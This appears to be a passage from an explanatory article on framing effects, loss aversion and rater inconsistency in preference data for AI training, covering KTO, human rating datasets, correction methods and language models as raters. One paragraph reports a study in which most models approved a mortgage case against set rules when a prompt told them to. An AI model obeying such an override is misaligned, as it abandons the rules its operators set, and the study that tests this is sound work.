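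The labels were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real raters are biased or whether the method would detect their bias. Every question in the experiment had a correct answer, but neither option in the disease problem is correct, so there is no obvious way to decide which of the two majorities should get the lower beta.

### What raters are comparing

A choice model can also be wrong about what people are comparing when they choose between two things. In early work on learning from comparisons, people often watched pairs of short clips of a robot or a simulated character and chose the better one. The standard model assumed that they compared the total reward within each clip, called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead compare regret, which is how far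 the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. In the first clip the robot has done as well as possible, so its regret is 0. In the second it ends up seven steps away and will lose at least 9 points in total instead of 5, so its regret is 4. Given that difference in regret, the logistic function predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

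Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described human preferences better than the partial return model and led to better learned reward functions. They left tests with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind modern language models, to later work. They also proved that the regret model, unlike the partial return model, is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine the reward function. The proof doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that people choose according to regret.

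A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The algorithm then learns how good each action is compared with the best one available, and uses this as the reward for the action. A developer who misunderstands what raters are judging can therefore end up with the wrong reward function, even if the raters are perfectly consistent.

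### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

The best-known attempt to build prospect theory into AI training is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed as an alternative to learning from comparisons between answers. KTO only needs each answer to be labelled desirable or undesirable. It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO calculates:

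r = log(probability of y under the model in training ÷ probability of y under the starting model)

v = λ_D · σ(β · (r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U · σ(β · (z₀ − r)) if the answer is undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function, and the model is trained to maximise the average v. The quantity r is 0 if training has not changed the answer's probability and 0.69 if training has doubled it. Making a desirable answer more likely or an undesirable one less likely raises v. Beta controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two lambdas set how much each kind of answer counts.

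The reference point z₀ is roughly the average r of the answers that the model in training would produce. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, and replaces any negative estimate with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this reference point by assuming that people judge an answer against all possible answers. Because z₀ comes entirely from the model's probabilities, it does not depend on what any rater expected or had just read.

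KTO's link to prospect theory is looser than its name suggests. It leaves out probability weighting, which is reasonable because raters never see the probabilities of a language model's answers. It also replaces the 1992 value function with the logistic curve, because the original caused numerical problems in training. Both curves flatten in each direction from the reference point, but the logistic curve is symmetric, so a gain and a loss of the same size change v by the same amount.

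Loss aversion can therefore enter KTO only through the two lambdas, which both equal 1 by default. Even when they differ, they weight desirable and undesirable answers, rather than results above and below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect desirable answers to fall above the reference point and undesirable ones below it only once training has finished. After adjusting for the number of answers of each kind, they generally recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, they suggest giving undesirable answers more weight.

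They chose these weights based on benchmark scores and estimated nothing from raters' behaviour. They also write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

The rival method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), has more loss aversion built in. It learns from pairs of answers and uses the logarithm of the logistic function as its curve. On that curve, a gain of 1 unit from the reference point adds 0.38 and a loss of 1 unit subtracts 0.62, a ratio of about 1.6. But the curve bends the same way throughout, so it lacks the S shape that prospect theory uses to explain risk seeking over losses.

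In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still beat DPO on one model after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers. The table shows how changing parts of the method affected results on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | 53.5 | 52.6 |
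| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The S-shaped curve clearly helped in this test, and the reference point helped somewhat. But the version closest to Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion, in which undesirable answers count double, did much worse than the default.

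These results are weak evidence that KTO works because it matches human psychology. The labels in this test came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that the paper describes as synthetic feedback, so KTO had no human raters' loss aversion to capture. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a purely statistical explanation. The S-shaped curve is almost flat far from the reference point, so examples that are very hard to fit, many of which may be mislabelled, have little influence. KTO may also ignore examples that are difficult but correct.

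This wouldn't protect a system from framing effects. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers, KTO with equal lambdas makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. In the pooled 1981 data, 53% chose the gamble, so KTO would favour it. If most of the answers had come from the gain frame, KTO would favour the sure option.

KTO remained in use after 2024. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO's formula because it can handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples. This practical advantage has little to do with how people weigh gains and losses.

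### Measured biases of people who rate AI outputs

All of this work would be easier to assess if researchers knew how biased raters are. There is direct evidence that raters are inconsistent, but much less on whether framing, order or anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number or first impression) shifts their judgements in a particular direction. One reason, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, is that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same answer by the same person, or ratings collected with different wording, so researchers can't use them to detect such effects.

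Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same people had rated identical or similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers looked more closely at 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and AI model were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. Those labels are partly a matter of definition, because the researchers distinguished them by content, for example by assuming that nobody has a real opinion about a greeting.

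PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, comes closer to a test of framing. It included three pairs of prompts in which both prompts meant roughly the same thing but were worded differently. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 71% differed by 15 points or less and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

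These figures do not measure a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. None of the pairs compared gains with losses, and some of the differences in wording may have suggested real differences in harm. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency would have occurred with identical wording. A framing effect also requires a shift in the average rating, and individual ratings can vary a lot without changing the average.

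Ghafouri and colleagues found that more inconsistent raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

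The conditions in which paid raters work might also bias their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit datasets for this bias, but describes it only as "plausible and testable".

The experiments on lotteries and diseases can't fill this gap, because choosing the better of two chatbot answers is a different task. A direct test would randomly assign raters to different wordings of the same comparison. If each rater made one choice, the study would need about 330 raters per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 10-point difference DeKay found with complete descriptions.

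## Correcting biased judgements before or after they are collected

A developer who suspects that wording is swaying raters can change the question, adjust the answers afterwards, or let raters reconsider them. Each can make the judgements more consistent. But developers cannot tell raters' values from their biases by behaviour alone, so someone still has to decide what the judgements should measure.

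### Completing the description

The simplest change is to give raters all the relevant information. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions removed more than half of the framing effect, and a clear majority chose the sure option under both wordings. A developer still wouldn't know which wording was right, but the choice between them would affect the judgements less.

This works for the facts and instructions that raters receive, but it is harder to apply to the answers they compare, because the wording is part of what they are judging. For example, a rater may have good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer that mentions only the survivors to one that also mentions the deaths, or the reverse.

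Developers can also show raters both versions of a choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Benjamin and others in which people chose between simple lotteries and also between equivalent lotteries that took place in stages. When people later saw both descriptions together, they tended to revise their choices towards what expected utility theory requires.

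However, people who see both versions don't necessarily give an answer that falls between the ones they would give to each version alone. In Gaines's pandemic experiment, the sure option was most popular when the text gave both numbers. Showing both frames creates another version of the question, which may have its own effect on choices.

### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices fit a choice model, whereas researchers usually look for a model that fits the raters. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

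The researchers tried to get some participants to judge paths by partial return (the points collected along the path) and others by regret (how far the path fell short of the best possible play). Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so they could calculate which path was better under each model. The table shows whether people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

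| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Changed only the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical in real training, because it requires the scores that RLHF is supposed to discover. Teaching is practical, but regret is hard to calculate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning about regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. Teaching also had less room to improve judgements, because untrained participants already judged largely by regret.

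In the simplest version, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect. A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. It reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither significantly shifted answers towards its intended model, and the new question significantly shifted them towards the regret model instead.

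Choices that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward function. The researchers learned a reward function from each group's choices and checked whether it led to near-optimal play. The trained groups' reward functions usually did so more often than the control group's, even when training in regret had not detectably changed people's choices in the new game. But when people learned partial return and stayed in the same game, their reward functions led to near-optimal play less often than the control group's.

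The groups were also very small, with nine or ten people in each. Each person made dozens of choices, and the significance tests compare individual choices, so they may overstate how far the results would extend to other people. The researchers did not test whether training reduces framing effects or changes attitudes to risk.

A more basic objection is that the new questions are about different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, where winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way. A more precise question is an improvement if the developer knows which of these the reward model should capture. Otherwise, training the raters can hide the problem, because raters who have learned to follow a model will give answers that fit it whether or not it captures what they care about.

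Telling raters what their answers are for can also change those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others, who found that people who believe they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have.

### Adjusting a health valuation

Health researchers have faced a similar problem for much longer. To compare treatments, they need to know how good or bad it is to live in a given state of health, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. One way is to ask people what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

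Suppose a patient is indifferent between staying in a health state and a treatment that has a 90% chance of restoring full health and a 10% chance of causing death. Expected utility theory gives the health state a value of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.90. But if the patient is loss averse, they are reluctant to accept treatment partly because they give extra weight to the possible loss, so the state's true value may be below 0.90.

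Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed correcting such valuations with prospect theory. They accept expected utility theory as a guide to good decisions, but argue that using it to interpret people's answers biases the results, because people don't answer as it predicts.

If the patient treats the present health state as the reference point and U is its value, a cure is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. For the patient to be indifferent, the two must balance:

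w⁺(0.9) · (1 − U) = λ · w⁻(0.1) · U

U = w⁺(0.9) ÷ [w⁺(0.9) + λ · w⁻(0.1)]

The 1992 formulas give a weight of 0.712 to the 90% chance of a gain and 0.170 to the 10% chance of a loss. With a lambda of 2.25, U is 0.712 ÷ (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. The table shows how U depends on lambda.

| Assumption | Value of the health state | Value of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 0.90 | 0.10 |
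| Prospect theory, lambda 2.25 (1992 median) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Prospect theory, lambda 1.955 (Brown and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Prospect theory, lambda 1.31 (Walasek and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Prospect theory, lambda 1 (no loss aversion) | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Correcting the answer with the 1992 prospect theory parameters multiplies the implied value of a cure by 3.5. Disagreement about the average lambda, the loss-aversion parameter, is enough on its own to move that multiplier between 2.4 and 3.5.

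The state's value also depends on the patient's reference point. If the patient compares everything with death, all the outcomes are gains, lambda drops out and the state is worth 0.71. If the patient compares everything with full health, all the outcomes are losses, lambda cancels and the state is worth 0.83. We can't tell from the patient's answer which comparison they made.

An average correction can also be badly wrong for an individual. A gain-seeking patient with a lambda of 0.5 who gave the same answer would value the state at about 0.89. Correcting that answer with the 1992 median would lower it to 0.65, which is much further from 0.89 than the uncorrected 0.90. The correction also assumes that weights from 25 students' choices about money apply to a patient's choice about survival, which is a big assumption.

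In their own experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the same utilities. In one, people state the probability that makes a gamble as good as a sure outcome. In the other, people state the sure outcome that is as good as a fixed gamble. Under expected utility theory the two should agree, but they systematically differed, and the correction removed the difference. This is good evidence that the correction reflects a real pattern in how people answer, at least on average. It doesn't prove that the corrected values are right, since both methods could give the same wrong value.

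But using the uncorrected 0.90 also means assuming something about the patient, that they have a lambda of 1 and weight every probability accurately, which is a poor description of most people in these experiments. A researcher who doubts the 1992 parameters can report a range of corrected values. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the correction only where researchers can't work through the biases with the person in an interactive session.

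### Letting people reconsider

The statistician Leonard Savage broke a rule of his own theory when he answered Allais's questions about gambles in Paris in 1952. Under this independence rule, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change which one a person prefers. After thinking it over, Savage reversed one of his choices. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him as concluding that he had "corrected an error".

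In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the rule then read a defence of it, while those who followed it read Allais's case for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common response.

The sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical, but Herweg and colleagues report that later experiments with real incentives confirmed the result. In one with 147 people, arguments persuaded 32 of the 60 who had broken the rule to follow it. But the arguments also persuaded 31 of the 87 who had followed it to switch to Allais's pattern, so the share who broke the rule stayed at about 41%.

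Nielsen and Rehbeck confronted people with their own principles instead of an expert's argument. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw six rules from decision theory as diagrams with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or choose for themselves. About 85% accepted a typical rule. To check that people weren't accepting everything, the researchers also showed them the opposite of each rule, which about 10% accepted.

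Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. When someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the choices and the rule and explained the conflict. The person could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both as they were.

| Accepted rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
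|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| If A is the best of A, B and C, choose A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Never choose a dominated gamble | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The opposites of the six rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining responses were other changes. The four rules listed separately are a selection.)

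The overall figure of 47% suggests that people regard many violations as mistakes. The evidence is weaker for independence, the rule at issue in the Allais paradox. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Some of them were probably willing to follow whatever rule they were shown.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule and found that people favoured the standard rule over its opposite only for the top two rules in the table, which compare A, B and C. They confirmed the result, with smaller effects, in their own experiment on the rule about the best of three options.

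People who did worse on a short reasoning test also seemed more willing to defer to the independence rule. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this correlation is hard to interpret.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look more attractive, so they left them out. They also displayed the gambles in a way that gave people a reason to reject the rules. In one problem, a random draw decided which column of this table would be paid:

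| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38%, so Gamble 1 dominates. Yet someone who picks Gamble 1 may end up in the last column with nothing, knowing that Gamble 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose Gamble 2.

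Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person stood by their choices and rejected the rule. Nearly 70% of the clear cases were intentional. More people intentionally broke the rule that A should beat C than broke it by mistake, although participants in the 2022 experiment had mostly corrected themselves on that rule.

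The 70% figure doesn't apply to violations in general, because the researchers chose gambles likely to provoke regret and did not test independence itself. But the contrast between the two experiments shows that people's reconsidered judgements also depend on presentation. A developer who asks raters to reconsider could reduce the pressure by showing them their conflicting judgements without an argument for either, and letting them keep both. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions took about an hour, so this is more realistic for a sample of judgements than for a whole dataset.

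### Which frame should count?

The case for correction is clearest when inconsistent choices leave people worse off whatever happens, as the two popular choices between gains and losses of money did in the 1981 article. Those choices are hard to defend once they are combined. But even here, we can't tell from the inconsistency which choice was the mistake, because a person could avoid the inferior combination by changing just one of them, either gambling on the $1,000 gain or accepting the sure loss of $750.

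The disease problem gives even less guidance, because neither majority choice is worse by any agreed standard. Averaging the answers to the two versions would correct the bias only if both wordings distorted people's judgement equally.

Leaving the data uncorrected is also a decision, because the more common wording can then determine which option scores higher without anyone having considered whether it should. A deliberate correction at least makes the assumption visible, so others can challenge it.

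The case against correction is stronger for loss aversion. Someone who knows that losing $100 would upset them more than winning $100 would please them has a good reason to turn down an even bet. An adviser who set this person's lambda to 1 and recommended the bet would ignore something the person cares about. The same defence doesn't work for the disease problem, because lambda plays no part in the reversal there and the outcomes for the 600 people are the same under either wording.

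Whether to correct for loss aversion also depends on what the judgement is for. If the patient in the health example is deciding whether to have the treatment, the fear of dying from it is a legitimate part of the decision, and a doctor shouldn't override it by pointing to a corrected value of 0.65. But if a health service uses the same answer to compare two painkillers that carry no risk of death, it needs to know how bad the condition is to live with, and the patient's aversion to a deadly gamble is irrelevant. A corrected value would then be better, provided the correction is accurate.

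Raters' judgements can also have several uses. An AI system that advises someone about their savings should consider how strongly that person dislikes losses, but a rater's own dislike of losses shouldn't affect a score for whether the advice is factually correct. Developers who adjust ratings should therefore keep the original answers and a record of the wording each rater saw, so that they can undo a correction based on the wrong estimate of loss aversion (lambda), or one that suits one use of the data but not another.

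## Language models as raters and as stand-ins for people

Language models now supply some of the ratings that developers use to train other models, as in UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset that Ethayarajh and colleagues used to compare versions of KTO. Researchers also use models in place of participants in psychology experiments. On the disease problem, a model used as a rater should give the same answer under both wordings, while a simulated participant should shift about as much as people do, by around 28 percentage points.

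In recent tests, models have often chosen the sure option under both wordings. But when the prompt named the experiment, one model showed a larger framing effect than people do. Another model's stated probabilities shifted a lot, while its choices hardly changed.

### When the model knows the experiment

The main difficulty, as Bose points out in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), is that models learn from text that describes the famous experiments and their results in detail. A model that reverses its choice on the disease problem may be sensitive to wording, or it may have recognised the experiment and produced the expected answer. Familiarity with the experiment could also hide a bias, since textbooks explain why the two majority choices are inconsistent.

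To separate these possibilities, Bose gave the same tasks to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with two kinds of prompt. The "named" prompt identified the psychological effect under study, while the "blind" prompt presented the task as a routine exercise and used no psychological terms. The scenario was either the disease problem or an invented equivalent about a logistics failure. Some prompts also included a sentence describing the model's personality, for example as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others.

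The table shows the share of answers favouring the sure option in the gain version minus the share in the loss version, so 0.50 would match Tversky and Kahneman's original 50-point gap.

| Scenario | Prompt | No personality described | Sceptical personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | blind | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| Disease problem | named | 0.619 | −0.319 |
| Invented equivalent | blind | 0.019 | −0.144 |
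| Invented equivalent | named | 0.787 | −0.456 |

When the prompt named the experiment and described no personality, the model chose the sure option in the disease problem 99.4% of the time in the gain version and 37.5% in the loss version. This gap is larger than in the original study and more than twice as large as in Many Labs 1. If the model was imitating people, it exaggerated the textbook result.

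Recall of the published percentages doesn't explain this, because the effect was larger on the invented scenario. Bose suggests the model may have learned a general script in which people reverse their choices in framing experiments. The name of the effect may also have worked as an instruction. The reversal under the sceptical personality fits either explanation, since a model that can identify the expected answer might well give the opposite one when its prompt favours disagreement.

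Naming an experiment doesn't always produce the textbook result, though. Bose found no meaningful sunk-cost effect (continuing a project because of money already spent) even when the prompt named the effect. Naming a well-known conformity experiment made gpt-oss-120B go along with a wrong majority 83% of the time, but had almost no effect on two Llama models. Bose tested framing on only one model, with one scenario of each kind. Bose also has not yet tried giving a task the wrong name, which would help to show whether the model recognises the experiment or just follows the label.

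The blind results are also weaker evidence against a framing effect than they seem. Without a described personality, the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, so its inclination towards the gamble could have changed considerably without changing its answers.

### Stable choices, shifting probabilities

Something similar happened with Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the disease problem and an edited version of it, and collected 500 responses to each wording.

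| Version | Chose the sure option: gain / loss | Change in the gamble's probability, gain to loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% / 97% | +34 points |
| Edited | 100% / 100% | −11 points |

Jev's choices hardly change with framing, but the probability it gives to the gamble does. On the original problem, that probability rose from about 5% in the gain version to about 40% in the loss version. On the edited problem, it fell between the gain and loss versions. Jev's judgements therefore depend on wording, but they don't consistently shift the way people's do. The experiment can't show which direction is more typical because it used only two scenarios, and repeating a prompt hundreds of times only shows how much the answers to that prompt vary.

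The probabilities matter if software acts on them. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the model's confidence is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. If confidence falls from 83% to 77%, the request goes to a person, even though the model's top option is the same.

If a developer trained a reward model on Jev's probabilities, the Bradley-Terry formula would make the sure option's reward higher than the risky option's by about 2.9 in the gain version and 0.4 in the loss version. Checking only which option Jev chose would miss most of that difference.

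In another of their tests, Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the occupation alone. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the well-known version of the problem and incorrectly all 500 times on an edited one. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time. Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim that Jev had memorised the original, but a good score on a classic problem is poor evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

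### New scenarios and emotional stories

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tried to avoid familiar decision problems by writing new scenarios. In each, the model chose between three options worth half a point on average: a sure half point, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points. Each scenario had two versions, one emphasising an opportunity and the other a threat.

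GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without extended reasoning, answered each version 25 times. Payne scored the three options from 0 for the safest to 2 for the riskiest, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A result of +2 would mean that a model always chose the safest option in the gain version and the riskiest in the loss version.

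| Scenario | Average effect | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route dispute | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

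(The averages are calculated from Payne's figures for each model.)

Payne claims in the abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The table doesn't support this, because the sports scenario has by far the largest effect. However, the two direct military confrontations shifted all five models in the usual direction when written in English, while the career scenario shifted all five the other way.

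The large sports effect is also weak evidence of a framing bias. In the gain version the game is tied, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who wants to win has good reason to play safe in a tied game and take risks when far behind, and GPT-4o gave roughly this explanation. The two versions describe different situations, so choosing differently doesn't violate description invariance. The maritime crisis seems to have the same problem, since o3's answers refer to restoring sovereignty in one version and gaining additional control in the other.

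When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in mathematical notation, the framing effect disappeared, and both models always treated the options as equally good. Payne concludes that the bias comes from language. But o3's quoted solutions start from a value function proportional to the outcome, which makes the three options equal by definition. The result shows the models can do the calculation, but it doesn't explain why they chose as they did in the stories.

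In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories change language models' decisions when explicit rules already determine the answer. In one case, someone applies to refinance a mortgage with a credit score of 672, below the required 680, so the model should refuse. Some prompts added a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and others added a neutral passage of similar length.

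Across eight models and 162 prompts about healthcare, finance and education, the stories made almost no difference (a Cohen's h of 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points when approvals and refusals are evenly split). The models did respond to the relevant facts, passing 82% of the checks in which those facts changed. The effect remained negligible when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore the stories. But seven of the eight models complied when a prompt directly told them to approve the case regardless.

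Chun and Elkins contrast their result with effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in people, but those figures come from earlier research on other tasks, such as jurors disregarding inadmissible evidence. Their experiment is good evidence that these models can apply a clear rule despite an emotional appeal, but much weaker evidence about the disease problem, where both wordings are relevant and no rule determines the answer.

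### Simulating the original participants

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published experiments, including Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 framing problems, with language models in place of the participants. They tested ten models with four kinds of prompt. The simplest gave no description of a participant, while the others added an instruction to act as one, then demographic details and finally a life story.

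The same team examined these simulations further in Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They scored 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported. Running one model through the whole set with 6,588 simulated participants cost between $0.20 and about $10, which helps explain researchers' interest.

On the framing task, most combinations of model and prompt favoured the sure option under both wordings, so they missed the experiment's famous reversal. This happened even though three of the four prompts told the model it was in a psychology experiment. The results resemble Bose's blind results more than the named ones, perhaps because these prompts didn't say which effect the experiment was about.

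The simulations were unreliable on other effects too. When people had shown an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. Overestimates were more common than underestimates.

For example, in one study people read about a company chairman who knowingly causes a side effect. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of people said he caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. In the simulations, the median figures were 95.7% and 0%. Anyone using the simulations to plan a study would get the direction of the effect right but greatly underestimate how much people disagree.

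Liu and colleagues also calculated two overall scores. One estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. The other measures how closely the effect sizes agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table compares the best simulation's scores with those expected from a repetition with human participants if the published effects were true.

| Measure | Best simulation | Expected from repeating the studies on people |
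|---|---|---|
| Agreement on conclusions | 0.589 | 0.848 |
| Agreement on effect sizes | 0.292 | 0.972 |

The comparison uses the original studies' effect sizes, which is a drawback for framing because a simulation that matched the smaller gap in Many Labs 1 would score lower for falling short of the 1981 result. But that can't explain why some models showed no reversal at all.

Describing participants in more detail didn't reliably help. Adding demographic details to the instruction to act as a participant raised agreement on conclusions by 0.034 on average, but the uncertainty range included zero. Adding life stories gave no further improvement.

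In their two reports, Liu and colleagues also reached opposite conclusions about picking a model at random for each simulated participant. Mixing models this way gave worse results than a typical single model under the scoring in HumanStudy-Bench, but better results than nine of the ten models on each measure under the revised scoring. Researchers choosing a method should therefore be cautious about small differences in these scores.

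In HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested whether recognising an experiment explains how well a model simulates it. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source of the chairman study in every run and gpt-oss-120B did so in only 5%, but both reproduced the result almost perfectly. For a well-known game about trusting a stranger with money, DeepSeek identified the source in 95% of runs and gpt-oss in 65%, yet both simulated people's behaviour poorly. Rewording the materials of these two studies, or removing names from them, lowered average agreement by at most 5.2 percentage points.

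This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to be able to name an experiment to reproduce its result, and that being able to name it isn't enough. The test didn't include framing, though, and a model can be influenced by text whose source it can't identify. Liu and colleagues argue that memorisation would only raise the scores, so the true gap between models and people may be larger. But familiarity could also lower the scores, because a model that has learned to avoid a famous bias would do worse as a simulated participant.

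Liu and colleagues advise against relying on the scores alone for consequential decisions in areas such as public policy, health or hiring. Researchers can still use simulations to find confusing instructions or try out an analysis, but they need data from people to estimate an effect.

### What a consistent rater would offer

When a developer pools human answers to the disease problem, the result depends on which wording was more common in the data. A model that picks the sure option 99% of the time under both wordings avoids this problem, which is a clear advantage in a rater.

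A language model that chose the sure option 99% of the time, however the options were worded, could still misrepresent what people think. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a lead of 4.6 in log-odds for the sure option. The participants in DeKay's experiment who read complete descriptions gave it a lead of only about 0.85. The language model would agree with most of them but greatly understate how divided they were. A language model that chose the gamble 99% of the time would be equally consistent and disagree with most of them.

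Consistency is most useful when a rule or a fact determines the right answer, as in the mortgage example. Even then, someone has to check the answers, because Jev was perfectly consistent on the edited occupation problem but always wrong. A developer should also test for other biases. Imperatrice and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models evaluating text were influenced by the order of the answers and favoured their own outputs.

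When the question is about values, the developer has to compare the model's ratings with people's. People's answers depend on the wording, so the developer must still decide which ones to treat as the standard, such as those given after reading complete descriptions or after reconsidering. Using a model as the rater can hide this decision, because the model's training may already have favoured one set of answers. Training can also add biases. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Itay Itzhak and others found that training models to follow instructions (instruction tuning) can strengthen the certainty effect.
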